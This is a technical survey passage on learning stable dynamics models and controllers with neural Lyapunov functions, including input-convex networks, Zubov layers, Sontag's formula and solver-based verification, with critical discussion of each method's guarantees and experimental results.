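f = f̂ − n(n·f̂) − n·ω·(1 − V²).

Here ω is another learned function, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Along the model's trajectories, V changes at the rate −‖∇V‖·ω·(1 − V²), so V falls where V < 1, stays constant where V = 1 and rises where V > 1.

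The layer can reproduce ẋ = −x + x³ exactly with V = x² and ω = |x|/(1 + x²). For x > 0, n = 1 and f = −ω(1 − x⁴) = −x(1 − x²), which is the true velocity. The case x < 0 works the same way. The set V < 1 is the interval from −1 to 1.

The stability projection does not change a nominal velocity f̂ that already satisfies the decrease condition, whereas the Zubov layer replaces the component of f̂ along ∇V at every state. The networks V and ω therefore have to learn that component, and f̂ contributes only the motion along the level sets of V.

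Harting and colleagues prove two main results:

- If V has its only stationary point at the origin and the functions are regular enough for the Lipschitz lemma, the origin is asymptotically stable and its region of attraction is exactly the set V < 1. Quadratic bounds on V and its rate of decrease near the origin make the stability exponential.
- On any compact subset of the true region of attraction, with the origin in its interior, the layer can approximate every sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable origin to any accuracy, provided the networks for f̂, V and ω can approximate every function of the required kind.

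The second result covers a case that Min and Azizan's theorem does not. They had proved that projecting a network's output does not reduce its approximation power when the constraint is known in advance and its coefficients never all vanish at once. Here V has to be learned, and ∇V vanishes at the origin. Harting and colleagues' proof constructs a suitable target, V(x) = tanh(∫‖x(t)‖² dt), where the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x. It is still unknown whether the networks they actually use for V and ω can approximate every admissible function.

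An ICNN would satisfy the stationary-point condition, but its sublevel sets are convex, and regions of attraction often aren't. Harting and colleagues instead used a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), defined as half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is an invertible network with bounded stretching.

They tested the layer on three two-dimensional systems with non-convex regions of attraction. Two were Van der Pol oscillators run backwards in time, whose motion becomes more abrupt as a parameter μ increases, and the third was a model of two electrical machines on a power grid. They compared the region of attraction with one from a degree-6 sum-of-squares polynomial, which requires the system's equations, and the trajectories with those from Manek and Kolter's global projection.

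| System | Region accuracy, Zubov layer | Region accuracy, sum of squares | Mean trajectory error, Zubov layer | Mean trajectory error, global projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.988 | 0.933 | 0.018 | 0.603 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.979 | 0.848 | 0.524 | 0.571 |
| Two machines | 0.965 | 0.648 | 0.162 | 0.075 |

At μ = 3 the median error was 0.078 for the Zubov layer and 0.653 for the global projection. The mean does not show this large difference because a few badly modelled trajectories raised it for the layer. On the two-machine system the global projection did better. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to the velocities makes this system globally stable, so the global model loses little by assuming global stability.

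### Settling onto a cycle

Some systems settle into an oscillation instead of coming to rest. For these, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, replace the equilibrium with a set S, such as a circle, and write P(z) for the point of S nearest to z. Their Lyapunov candidate is V(z) = σ(q(z) − q(P(z))) + ε‖z − P(z)‖², where q is an ICNN. The stability projection draws states towards S, and a second correction cancels any velocity that would carry a state off S. Since the shape of a real cycle is rarely known, they define the circle in transformed coordinates z = φ(x), where φ is an invertible network learned in training. As printed, their model applies φ⁻¹ to the velocity in these coordinates. The stability proof for x instead requires the inverse of φ's Jacobian matrix, which is how velocities transform.

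Takeishi and Kawahara tested the method on simulated flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals once the flow has developed. They compressed each snapshot from 89,351 numbers to 26 and trained the model on 600 snapshots from before regular shedding began. The model then predicted a plausible steady oscillation, slightly out of phase with the true one. Neither an unconstrained model nor one with a stable equilibrium did so.

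### A stable model of an unstable system

All these theorems describe the learned model, so they hold even if the data came from an unstable system. Suppose the true system is ẋ = x, which moves away from the origin. The projected model still converges, so at x = 1 its velocity is negative while the true velocity is 1, and training can't bring the error there below 1. A large error that persists however big the network is gives a reason to doubt that the true system is stable.

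There may be no such warning if the data cover only part of the state space. Suppose we sample ẋ = −x + x³ only between −½ and ½. With V = x² and α = 1, the true velocities there already satisfy the decrease condition, so the model can fit them perfectly. It then predicts that a state starting at x = 2 converges to the origin, but the true state goes to infinity within about 0.14 units of time.

The Zubov layer guarantees convergence only within the set V < 1, which is the learned model's exact region of attraction but only an estimate of the real system's. In the two-machine test, about 3% of the states that the layer placed inside the region did not converge under the true equations. The sum-of-squares estimate contained no such states. A learned V certifies the real system only where the model's error is too small to cancel the decrease in V, and checking this requires a bound on the error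 between the data points as well as at them.

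## How are controllers learned together with a convex Lyapunov function?

The models in the previous section had no input. Steering a system requires a controller π, which maps the state to an input u = π(x), and a Lyapunov function V that decreases while the controller acts. Most of the systems below have the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, where the drift f is the motion without input and B(x) gives the direction and strength of the input's effect.

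The guarantees from training depend on whether the dynamics are known. If the drift is unknown, one can build a model, a controller and a Lyapunov function V that are exactly consistent with each other, but the real system may differ from the model. Known dynamics remove this mismatch, but V provably decreases only where someone has checked that it does. Some methods use a convex function that resembles a Lyapunov function but do not require it to decrease over time, so they give no stability guarantee.

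### Learning the drift, the controller and V together

Kashima and colleagues treat the case where B is known and f is not. They train three networks: a nominal drift f̂, a controller π, and the clipped ICNN candidate V with smoothed ReLUs. The corrected drift is

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)·(f̂(x) + B(x)π(x)) + W(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

This method applies the stability projection to the closed loop, which is the system with its controller switched on. The modeller chooses a function W that is positive away from the origin and sets the minimum rate at which the Lyapunov function V must fall. If f̂(0) = 0 and π(0) = 0, then V̇ ≤ −W along ẋ = f(x) + B(x)π(x), so the controller makes the learned model globally asymptotically stable for any weights. If W = αV, the stability is exponential.

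The training loss compares only f(x) with the measured velocity, and the data can come from runs with the input switched off. The controller still learns because it appears in the correction. For example, let ẋ = x + u with V = ½x², W = x² and π(x) = −kx. For x > 0, the corrected drift can be at most (k − 1)x, while the true drift is x. At x = 1, the model's error is therefore at least 2 when k = 0 and at least 1 when k = 1, and it can be zero once k reaches 2. Reducing the drift error raises k to 2. Every larger k fits equally well, so the loss does not penalize a gain that is larger than necessary.

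The choice of W can also limit the effect of disturbances. Suppose a disturbance d enters through a matrix B_d(x), and the output h(x) should stay small. If W(x) is at least ‖h(x)‖² + (4/γ²)‖∇V·B_d‖², then the total squared output, starting from rest, is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance. The factor 4/γ² is larger than necessary, since completing the square shows that 1/(4γ²) is enough.

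### From model error to a region of attraction

On the true system, V changes at the rate it has on the model plus ∇V·(f_true − f). The earlier gradient bound was ‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 2ε‖x‖ + L, where L comes from the norms of the weights. So V falls at every state where

‖f_true(x) − f(x)‖ < W(x) / (2ε‖x‖ + L).

Kashima and colleagues prove that if this inequality holds everywhere in a sublevel set of V except at the origin, then that set lies inside the true system's region of attraction under the learned controller.

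The inequality is hardest to meet near the equilibrium. If W is a multiple of ‖x‖², the permitted error shrinks like ‖x‖², because the denominator approaches L. If the model's slopes at the origin are slightly wrong, its error shrinks only like ‖x‖ and exceeds the bound close to the origin. Taken literally, the theorem therefore applies only if the learned drift has exactly the right linearisation at the origin. This restriction arises because the gradient bound does not vanish at the origin, although the true gradient of V does. With smoothed ReLUs, ‖∇V(x)‖ is at most some K‖x‖ on a bounded region, and using that bound instead would permit an error proportional to ‖x‖.

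Their test system was a Van der Pol oscillator, whose origin is unstable without control:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.3(1 − x₂²)x₂ + u.

Kashima and colleagues trained on 10,000 evenly spread states between −3 and 3 in each variable, with ε = 10 and W = 500‖x‖². The learned drift reproduced the oscillator's limit cycle, and in simulation the controller brought both the learned and the true system to rest. But the error bound failed at 13 of the 10,000 points. With ε = 0.001 and W = 1,000‖x‖², they report that the conditions hold and conclude that the controller provably stabilises the true system. If that check covered only the data points, as the first one did, the conditions remain unverified between those points and close to the origin. The new controller was also much larger than the old one, which they attribute to the conservative bound.

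### When the effect of the input is unknown too

*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* drops the assumption that B is known, and even that the input acts linearly. Its method, CoILS, learns a full model f̂(x, u) and corrects it by

f(x, u) = f̂(x, u) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)·f̂(x, π(x)) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

The correction depends on x alone and enforces the decrease in V only for the input u = π(x). Requiring V to decrease under every input would rule out most systems that can be steered, since bad inputs usually push the state away from the equilibrium. The controller is a network followed by a tanh and a scale factor, so its output never exceeds the motor's limits. The loss gives up to twice the weight to measurements whose input is close to π(x), because accuracy matters most there.

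V is the clipped candidate with an unrestricted network in place of the ICNN, so it may have extra stationary points. To avoid dividing by zero there, the method replaces ‖∇V‖² with max(‖∇V‖², 0.001). Where this cutoff is active, the correction may be too small, and V may increase. The paper's stability theorem is about the exact projection, so it assumes that V has no extra stationary points. The paper reports that most randomly initialised networks had none.

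A second theorem deals with the true system, including the states between data points. Let e be the largest error on the data, δ the largest distance from any pair (x, π(x)) to the nearest data point, L_f and L_m the Lipschitz constants of the true system and the model, and M the largest gradient of V outside a ball of radius r. If

(L_f + L_m)δ + e < αεr² / M,

then every trajectory reaches the ball. The argument is the same as Kashima and colleagues', with the Lipschitz constants covering the gaps. It also takes for granted that the trajectory stays in the region where the data lie. A decreasing V doesn't ensure this for a box-shaped region, which is why Kashima and colleagues ask for a whole sublevel set.

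The experiments used 100,000 random samples for each of three systems:

- a Van der Pol oscillator, with states up to 1.3 and inputs up to 5;
- an inverted pendulum, with states up to 4 and torques up to 5;
- a bicycle following a circle at constant speed, with errors in position and angle up to 0.8 and steering angles up to 0.4π.

In the simulated trajectories, the learned controller brought both the model and the true system to the equilibrium in all three cases. On the pendulum the two approached it quite differently, because small model errors near zero angular velocity slowed the true system down. (The paper describes the Van der Pol origin as already stable without control. With its parameter μ = 1 it is unstable, since the linearisation has eigenvalues with real part ½.)

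A rough calculation suggests that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the pendulum. The true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of about 33, and an accurate model needs a similar one. The samples fill a box of volume 640, so the distance δ to the nearest sample is typically about 0.1. The left side of the theorem's inequality is then at least 6.6, even if the model has no error on the data. The right side is about 0.44 with V = ½‖x‖², r = 1 and α = 5, the larger of the paper's two values. Closing this gap would mean shrinking δ by a factor of 15, which in three dimensions takes more than 3,000 times as many samples. The evidence for this controller therefore comes mostly from the successful simulation runs.

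### Sontag's formula

Once we have a control Lyapunov function, we don't need to train a controller at all. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, gave a formula that computes one. For a single input, let a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·B, so that V̇ = a + bu. Then

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b if b ≠ 0, and u = 0 if b = 0.

Substituting gives V̇ = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative unless a and b are both zero. This cannot happen away from the origin, because a control Lyapunov function requires a to be negative wherever the input has no effect on V. Sontag found the formula by solving a simple Riccati equation from optimal linear control. At each state, the formula gives the optimal feedback for the one-dimensional system ẏ = ay + bv with running cost b²y² + v².

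Despite the division by b, u goes smoothly to zero near a state where b = 0 and a < 0, because the numerator there is about b⁴/(2|a|) and u is therefore about −b³/(2|a|). Continuity is harder to guarantee at the origin, where a and b both vanish. When a = 0 the formula gives u = −b, which is small near the origin, whereas b² in place of b⁴ under the root would make u jump between −1 and 1. *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control* (2026) likewise attributes the formula's continuity at b = 0 to the fourth power. Continuity at the origin also requires that small inputs be enough to decrease V nearby.

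The formula breaks down if V is slightly wrong. Take ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u and the convex candidate V = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², which give a = (2x₁ − x₂)x₂ and b = 2x₂ − x₁. At (2, 1), a = 3 and b = 0, so no input can make V decrease and V isn't a control Lyapunov function. The formula gives u ≈ −302 at (2, 1.01) and u ≈ 298 at (2, 0.99).

Jongeneel and Schwan point out that if B is a constant direction and the state has two or more variables, every level set of V contains a state where ∇V is orthogonal to B, so no choice of V avoids states with b = 0. They derive this from a topological theorem and credit the result to Wilson and Byrnes, but there is also a short direct argument. For any direction w perpendicular to B, the level set has a point furthest along w because it is closed and bounded. The gradient at that point must be parallel to w, and is therefore orthogonal to B. With one state variable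 there is no such w, and b can stay nonzero everywhere except at the origin. The argument also covers several constant inputs, as long as there are fewer of them than state variables.

They offer this as an explanation for the large control values that Kashima and colleagues obtained from Sontag's formula with their learned V. It can't be the whole explanation, because the proposition holds for every V, including those that give small control values. The scale of V probably matters too. For ẋ = x + u and V = ½sx², the formula gives u = −(1 + √(1 + s²))x. The gain is 2.4 for s = 1 and 101 for s = 100, although both functions have the same sublevel sets. The choice W = 500‖x‖² forces V to be steep. Where b = 0 in the oscillator, the input has no effect on V̇, so the drift alone must make V decrease at a rate of at least 500‖x‖². Since ẋ₁ = x₂, this needs a slope of at least 500‖x‖ in the x₁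 direction. If V is about as steep in the x₂ direction elsewhere on the level set, b is in the hundreds, and u is roughly −b wherever b² is much larger than |a|.

Pauli and Barreau measured such effects on a Van der Pol oscillator with known dynamics. They compared Sontag's formula with a controller that solves a quadratic program for the smallest input satisfying V̇ ≤ −λV. They tested each controller with an exact quadratic V and with a learned V, which was a PLNet rather than an ICNN. A random search found no state where the learned V violated the control Lyapunov condition.

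| Controller | Median settling time (s) | Median control energy | Peak input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sontag, quadratic V | 18.1 | 12.1 | 41.8 |
| Sontag, learned V | 7.9 | 396 | 167 |
| QP, quadratic V | 28.8 | 49,000 | 7,113 |
| QP, learned V | 16.4 | 672 | 13,000 |
| Trained with V, fast decrease | 6.0 | 20,000 | 8,614 |
| Trained with V, rate divided by 1 + ‖x‖ | 12.6 | 166 | 28.7 |

The quadratic program needs a ≤ −λV wherever b = 0, which is stricter than a < 0, so its input can blow up even when V is a valid control Lyapunov function. Pauli and Barreau's own controller, in the last two rows, adds a correction to a linear feedback −Kx:

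u = −Kx − b·ReLU(h) / (b² + 0.1).

Here h is the amount by which V falls too slowly under the linear feedback alone. The constant 0.1 keeps the fraction b/(b² + 0.1) below 1.6, so division by a small b is no longer a problem. The peak of 8,614 in the fifth row must therefore come from h, which is large far from the origin because V is required to decrease very fast there. Dividing the required rate by 1 + ‖x‖ reduced the peak 300-fold but doubled the settling time.

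For systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u with limited inputs, CoILS can also apply the maximum input in whichever direction lowers V, u = −u_max·sign(b), where b = B(x)ᵀ∇V(x). This never exceeds the limit, but the input jumps wherever b changes sign, which for a constant B happens on every level set of V.

### Known dynamics, conditions checked at samples

With the singularity removed, Pauli and Barreau's correction supplies only a fraction of the missing decrease where b² is small compared with 0.1, and training has to make up the rest. Since the dynamics are known, they can compute the shortfall at any state, and they train by minimising its square over random states. Near the origin the linear feedback dominates, and they prove local exponential stability for any weights. Global stability would follow if the shortfall stayed below the prescribed rate at every state outside that neighbourhood,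 but they did not verify this formally. On a grid, they found violations only near the origin. In simulations with five random seeds, all runs converged from 12 starting states inside the training region and 12 outside it. The linear feedback alone failed from two of the 12 outside.

Mukherjee, Drgoňa and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Differentiable Predictive Control*, use the clipped ICNN candidate for V. Their setting is a known step rule x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) with limits on the states and inputs. They simulate the controller for N steps from each of m random starting states and minimise the average over all steps of

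ℓ(x, u) + Q_V·ReLU(V(x⁺) − V(x)) + Q_x·ReLU(h_x(x)) + Q_u·ReLU(h_u(u)),

where x⁺ is the next state. The term ℓ is an ordinary control cost, such as a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. The other terms penalise a rise in V and violations of the limits, which read h_x(x) ≤ 0 and h_u(u) ≤ 0, and each Q is a weight. Gradients flow back through the simulation to the weights of both the controller and V. As the penalty is already zero when V merely stays constant, it leaves no margin for states that training didn't visit.

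Their guarantee is statistical. After training, one draws m starting states at random and counts a run as successful if it respects the limits and V falls at every step. Let p̂ be the fraction of successes. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples can lie from its expected value, the true probability of success is at least

p̂ − √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

with confidence 1 − δ. For m = 3,333 and δ = 0.01 the subtracted term is 0.028, so a perfect score guarantees a success probability of 97.2%. To guarantee 99.9% in this way would take about 2.6 million runs. The starting states also have to be new ones. Training has already adjusted the weights to its own starting states, so success on those overstates the general rate.

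Even 97.2% is much weaker than a proof. A Lyapunov argument needs the decrease condition to hold at every state a trajectory visits, so one small region where V rises can trap trajectories that start elsewhere. Violations are most dangerous near the equilibrium, because every convergent trajectory must enter that region. In a square with sides of length 20, a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin covers about 0.008% of the area, so 3,333 uniformly drawn states will probably all miss it.

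Their first example shows how little a short check can reveal. It is an unstable two-variable linear system,

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + 0.5u,

with states between −10 and 10, inputs between −1 and 1, and N = 1. The combination y = x₁ + 5x₂ obeys y⁺ = 1.2y + 3.5u. If |y| is above 17.5, even the strongest allowed input can't stop it from growing. Such states make up 65% of the square, so no controller can stabilise the system from most of the region that the training states cover. A V that grows without bound must rise somewhere along each of these escaping trajectories, but a one-step check can still succeed at the start. Mukherjee and colleagues show plots in which the learned V decreases over a larger region than ‖x‖² does. That is a weak comparison, since a quadratic fitted to the system would normally do better than ‖x‖². Their other example is a model of a vertical take-off aircraft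 with six state variables and two thrusters.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli check that V decreases over whole boxes of states instead of at samples. They report that joint training from random weights often fails because a random controller may make the system unstable, and then no V can fit it. They first train the controller to imitate a linear one designed for the linearised system, then train V with the controller fixed, and only then train both. Between updates, they use gradient ascent to search for states where V rises and add any they find to the training set.

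### Convex costs over actions, without a decrease condition

In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns from stored records and can't try anything out on the real plant. It may therefore choose poor inputs in situations that the records don't cover. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, correct such inputs while the controller is running. They train a partially input-convex network c(s, a) to predict a cost, the sum of the deviations from the target temperature and polymer concentration in a simulated chemical reactor. The convex input is the action a, and s is the observed state. The controller proposes an action, and one gradient step improves it:

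a ← a − η∇ₐc(s, a).

They describe c as Lyapunov-like, but they did not train it as a Lyapunov function.

Convexity makes it easy to minimise c over actions, since small gradient steps lead towards the best action. Larger steps can overshoot. For example, if c = a², a step with η = 1.5 moves a from 1 to −2 and quadruples c. Durkin and colleagues had to tune the step size to avoid this.

Convexity in a does not determine whether the cost falls from one step to the next. In the system s⁺ = 2s + a with a between −1 and 1, the cost c(s, a) = |2s + a| is the size of the next state. This cost is convex in a, and its minimiser is the best possible action. Yet from s = 3 the best actions lead to 5, then 9, then 17, so c rises at every step, whereas a Lyapunov function would have to fall.

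A further obstacle in the reactor is that the controller observes the temperature and the concentrations of monomer and polymer, but not those of the initiator and the radicals that drive the reaction. The cost can be zero while these hidden concentrations are still far from equilibrium, so it isn't positive at every state except the equilibrium, as a Lyapunov candidate must be.

The correction still helped in simulation. The training data came from standard industrial controllers run with random settings, and scores were scaled so that the worst of these runs got 0 and the best got 100. For a controller that only imitated the data, the correction raised the average score over three tasks from 39.5 to 71.3, and the score on the hardest task from 4.7 to 66.9. Implicit Q-learning, a stronger method, improved only from 92.0 to 92.3. On reactor startup, the correction slightly lowered implicit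 Q-learning's average score, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised the score of its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1.

The convex network predicted the cost much less accurately than an ordinary one, with an R² of 0.73 against 0.99 and a mean error of 2.20 against 0.47. But over 100 runs it gave steadier corrections and lower costs. Often one network's correction raised the coolant temperature while the other's lowered it. Over one half-hour step, the deviations should depend almost linearly on small changes in the action, and the absolute value of a linear function is convex. The poor fit may therefore come more from the training or the exact architecture than from convexity itself.

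## How is the decrease condition proved for a known system, and how do input-convex candidates compare?

A candidate can meet the decrease condition at every training sample and still violate it between samples. If V falls by at least δ at each sample, and the change V(f(x)) − V(x) varies by at most L per unit of distance, the decrease is guaranteed only within δ/L of a sample. With δ = 0.01 and L = 30, that distance is about 0.0003. Covering a square with sides of length 24, the size used in the pendulum experiment below, would take more than a billion samples.

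Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a stability proof allows no errors, unlike most machine learning, which tolerates some on a test set. The proof has to cover whole regions of states at once, which an optimisation solver can do if the dynamics are known.

### Train, search for counterexamples, verify

Ledesma Martin and Pauli train a ReLU controller π together with V for a known step rule x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where x⁺ is the next state. The controller first trains for 1,000 epochs to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, the linear feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs for the linearised system. V then trains alone for 500 epochs, and finally both networks train together for another 500.

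A solver then checks the decrease condition over the whole region. If the check fails, the solver's counterexamples are added to the training set and joint training starts again.

The gradient search for violations runs every ten epochs and covers a larger box than the one to be certified. It is fast but can miss violations, so only the solver's check proves the decrease condition.

This is counterexample-guided training. Most of the scheme, including the gradient search, comes from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*. The earlier *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* used a solver's results to reduce violations during training for systems whose dynamics were given by a neural network.

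### How a solver handles one ReLU

The solver maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) over one small box, or cell, at a time. A negative maximum proves the decrease condition throughout that cell. The mixed-integer linear program has only linear constraints, but some of its variables must be 0 or 1.

The encoding starts with the range of every unit's input t over the cell. If a unit computes t = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −1.5 and 1.5, then t has centre 0.5 and radius 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so it lies between −2 and 3. The solver then writes z = ReLU(t) as

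t = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 3a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 2(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

If a = 1, then s = 0 and z = t, which requires t ≥ 0. If a = 0, then z = 0 and t = −s, which requires t ≤ 0. The constraints therefore hold exactly when z = ReLU(t). A unit whose input keeps one sign over the whole cell needs no binary variable, because its output is either always zero or always equal to its input. Smaller cells leave fewer units that need a binary variable, and each such unit can double the number of cases.

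The dynamics also contain sines, which linear constraints cannot express exactly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enclose f in each cell between two affine functions and let x⁺ lie anywhere between them. The computed maximum is then at least as large as the true one, so a negative maximum still proves the decrease condition. A positive maximum may be a false alarm, because it may come from a next state that the real system cannot reach from x.

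### Only half of the check is convex

Convexity of V does not make the decrease condition easy to check, because the solver maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) rather than minimising V. The term −V(x) is concave, so maximising it is a convex problem. Maximising V(x⁺) is not, because a convex function can have many local maxima on the edge of a region.

The linear-programming form of an ICNN turns this difference into a saving. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* replaces the equations of a ReLU ICNN by the inequalities

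z_{i+1} ≥ U_i z_i + W_i x + b_i and z_{i+1} ≥ 0,

without the second inequality if the last layer is linear. The smallest z_k that satisfies them is g(x). To see why, compare any solution z_i with the true activations. In the first layer z_1 is at least the true value, since it is at least both numbers whose maximum the ReLU takes. If z_i is at least the true value, then so is U_i z_i, because the entries of U_i are non-negative, and therefore so is z_{i+1}. By induction z_k ≥ g(x), and the true activations attain equality.

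V(x) has a minus sign in the Lyapunov check, so maximizing makes its copy as small as the inequalities allow, which is its exact value. The same holds for the clip, which is one more ReLU, and for the 1-norm if we replace each |x_j| by a variable that is at least x_j and at least −x_j. We therefore need binary variables only for the copy of V at the next state, which has a plus sign, because the inequalities put no upper limit on z.

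A one-variable example shows both cases. Let V(x) = |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x and x⁺ = x/2. With q standing for ReLU(x) and p for ReLU(x⁺), the solver maximises

(2p − x⁺) − (2q − x), subject to q ≥ x, q ≥ 0, p ≥ x⁺, p ≥ 0.

Maximization pushes q down to exactly ReLU(x) but lets p grow without bound, so p needs an upper limit. An exact limit requires a binary variable.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli's encoding uses binary variables for both copies, so it could still be reduced in this way. The size of the reduction is unclear, since the controller and the next-state copy would keep their binary variables. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* schedules power stations so that the grid stays stable in each of 24 hours. Where the constraint bounded an ICNN's output from above, the linear form removed 1,680 binary variables and cut the average solving time from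 2.13 to 0.93 seconds on a small grid and from 47 to 30 seconds on a larger one. Where the constraint bounded the output from below, the binary variables had to stay. The small grid took 18.6 seconds, and on the larger one the solver found a feasible schedule within an hour in only 70% of cases.

With the squared norm, the objective also contains the quadratic term ε‖x⁺‖². Replacing the square of each component of x⁺ by its chord over that component's range would make this term linear. The proof would remain valid because the chord is never below the square over that range, and the gap between them is at most a quarter of the range's squared width.

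### The level that bounds the certified region

A trajectory can leave a box while V decreases, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli draw a larger outer box that contains every possible next state from the inner one. They compute c*, the minimum of V over the gap between the two boxes, and choose c slightly below it. If x is in the inner box and V(x) < c, then V(x⁺) < c because V decreases. Since V is at least c* in the gap, x⁺ must be in the inner box.

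With n state variables, the gap consists of 2n overlapping slabs, one for each side of the box. Each slab is a convex set, so for a convex V, finding the level c* takes 2n convex minimisations. For a ReLU ICNN with the 1-norm, these are linear programs because V is only minimised. For an unrestricted network, each minimisation is generally non-convex.

Because V is convex, V(ty) ≤ tV(y) for every t between 0 and 1, as in the discrete-time proof. The minimum over the gap therefore lies on the edge of the inner box, so the thickness of the slabs doesn't matter. The inequality also implies that V is at least c* everywhere outside the box, so the sublevel set has no separate piece further out. Ledesma Martin and Pauli state this containment for every continuous positive definite V, but an unrestricted network could fall below c again beyond the outer box. Their algorithm avoids the problem by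 keeping only the part of the sublevel set inside the box.

The solver can then enlarge the region without retraining by checking the square ring just outside the box, then the next ring, and so on until a check fails. A larger box allows a larger c.

### The states left out around the equilibrium

Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin from the check because numerical errors arise near the equilibrium, as described earlier. They state that the result does not establish asymptotic stability. Under further conditions it gives practical stability, meaning that trajectories reach the vicinity of the equilibrium and stay there.

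For their ICNN candidates, the omitted neighbourhood almost certainly also contains real violations. From a state in its flat region, a clipped candidate can decrease only if the next state is closer to the origin. Their pendulum model updates the angle by θ⁺ = θ + 0.05ω, so from a state (θ, 0) the angle stays the same for one step and the next state is at least as far from the origin, whatever the controller does.

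Unless g has a kink exactly at the origin, it either stays level or falls on one side along the θ axis, so V fails to decrease at states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The path-tracking model has the same structure, because the distance error doesn't change in one step when the heading error is zero. A successful check therefore means that training has shrunk the flat stretch of the axis until it fits inside the neighbourhood that the check omits. The remedies described earlier, xᵀPx in place of the norm or a smooth ICNN minus its tangent plane, would avoid this problem.

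### Six candidates on two systems

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six candidates on two systems, each with two state variables and a time step of 0.05 seconds. The first is an inverted pendulum with angle and angular velocity between −12 and 12. Its motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The second is a vehicle following a circle at constant speed, with distance and heading errors between −3 and 3.

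Two of the six candidates are clipped ICNNs, one with the squared norm and one with the 1-norm. Two more are unrestricted networks. One of these is g(x) − g(0), and the solver must also check that it is positive. The other has the same clip and 1-norm as the second ICNN. The fifth candidate is a PLNet whose invertible network G scales every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and the sixth is a quadratic, xᵀPx. The neural candidates have 321 to 342 parameters, and each controller has 177.

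Each candidate had five runs with different random seeds, each limited to 15 minutes. The tables give the mean certified area with its standard deviation, first within the training box and then after expansion. A round is one pass through joint training and verification. The time is the total for successful runs.

Inverted pendulum:

| Candidate | Area in the box | Area after expansion | Rounds | Time (s) |
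|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNN, squared norm | 33.6 ± 21.7 | 212 ± 140 | 5.3 | 359 |
| ICNN, 1-norm | 50.4 ± 18.4 | 256 ± 173 | 5.4 | 239 |
| Plain network | 40.1 ± 15.7 | 194 ± 124 | 5.4 | 243 |
| Plain network, clip and 1-norm | 24.5 ± 23.6 | 112 ± 137 | 9.4 | 274 |
| PLNet | 132.3 ± 11.2 | 821 ± 252 | 1.0 | 259 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 ± 0 | 324 ± 121 | 1.0 | 159 |

Path tracking:

| Candidate | Area in the box | Area after expansion | Rounds | Time (s) |
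|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNN, squared norm | 9.3 ± 2.9 | 16.2 ± 12.4 | 4.2 | 156 |
| ICNN, 1-norm | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 13.0 ± 6.8 | 3.4 | 107 |
| Plain network | 9.8 ± 3.6 | 16.0 ± 11.1 | 5.4 | 135 |
| Plain network, clip and 1-norm | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 8.6 ± 4.2 | 7.2 | 141 |
| PLNet | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 24.2 ± 8.1 | 1.4 | 156 |
| Quadratic | 12.1 ± 0 | 55.8 ± 14.6 | 1.0 | 73 |

The squared-norm ICNN failed in one pendulum run, the only failure for any candidate, and that run counts as an area of zero. If that run were excluded, the candidate's mean would be 42.0.

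The PLNet did best within the training box on both systems. On path tracking its lead over the quadratic was small, but after expansion the quadratic's region was more than twice as large as the PLNet's. On the pendulum the quadratic's expanded area is an underestimate, because the figures are consistent with four runs reaching the search limit, a box from −30 to 30, and one run stopping at 16.

On both systems, both ICNNs certified a smaller area on average than the quadratic. The quadratic is also convex, so convexity can't explain the difference. The quadratic was apparently not trained, since its area in the box was the same in all five runs and matches that of the quadratic from the linear regulator. Solving the regulator's equation with the paper's pendulum parameters gives V ≈ 97θ² + 26θω + 3.5ω², whose largest ellipse in the box has an area of 60.5.

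An ICNN of this size can approximate that quadratic closely over most of the box. The smaller areas probably come from training, because the loss penalises violations of the decrease condition but does not reward a large region. Every successful run proved decrease on the same box, so the area depended only on the shape of the sublevel sets. The quadratic's ellipse extends to ±12 in angular velocity but only to about ±2.3 in angle, and fills a tenth of the box.

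The PLNet's stretching bounds limit how thin its sublevel sets can be. If G stretches distances by at least μ and at most ν, the certified set in a box from −12 to 12 contains a disc of radius 12μ/ν. With μ = 0.5, the radius is 6 for ν = 1 and 3 for ν = 2. Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied ν with μ fixed at 0.5, using one seed. On the pendulum, the certified area in the box fell steadily from 262 at ν = 1 to 64 at ν = 16. On path tracking, ν = 1 also gave the largest area, 15.3, but the areas for the other values of ν followed no clear order. An ICNN's sublevel sets can be arbitrarily thin, so it has no comparable lower limit on the area.

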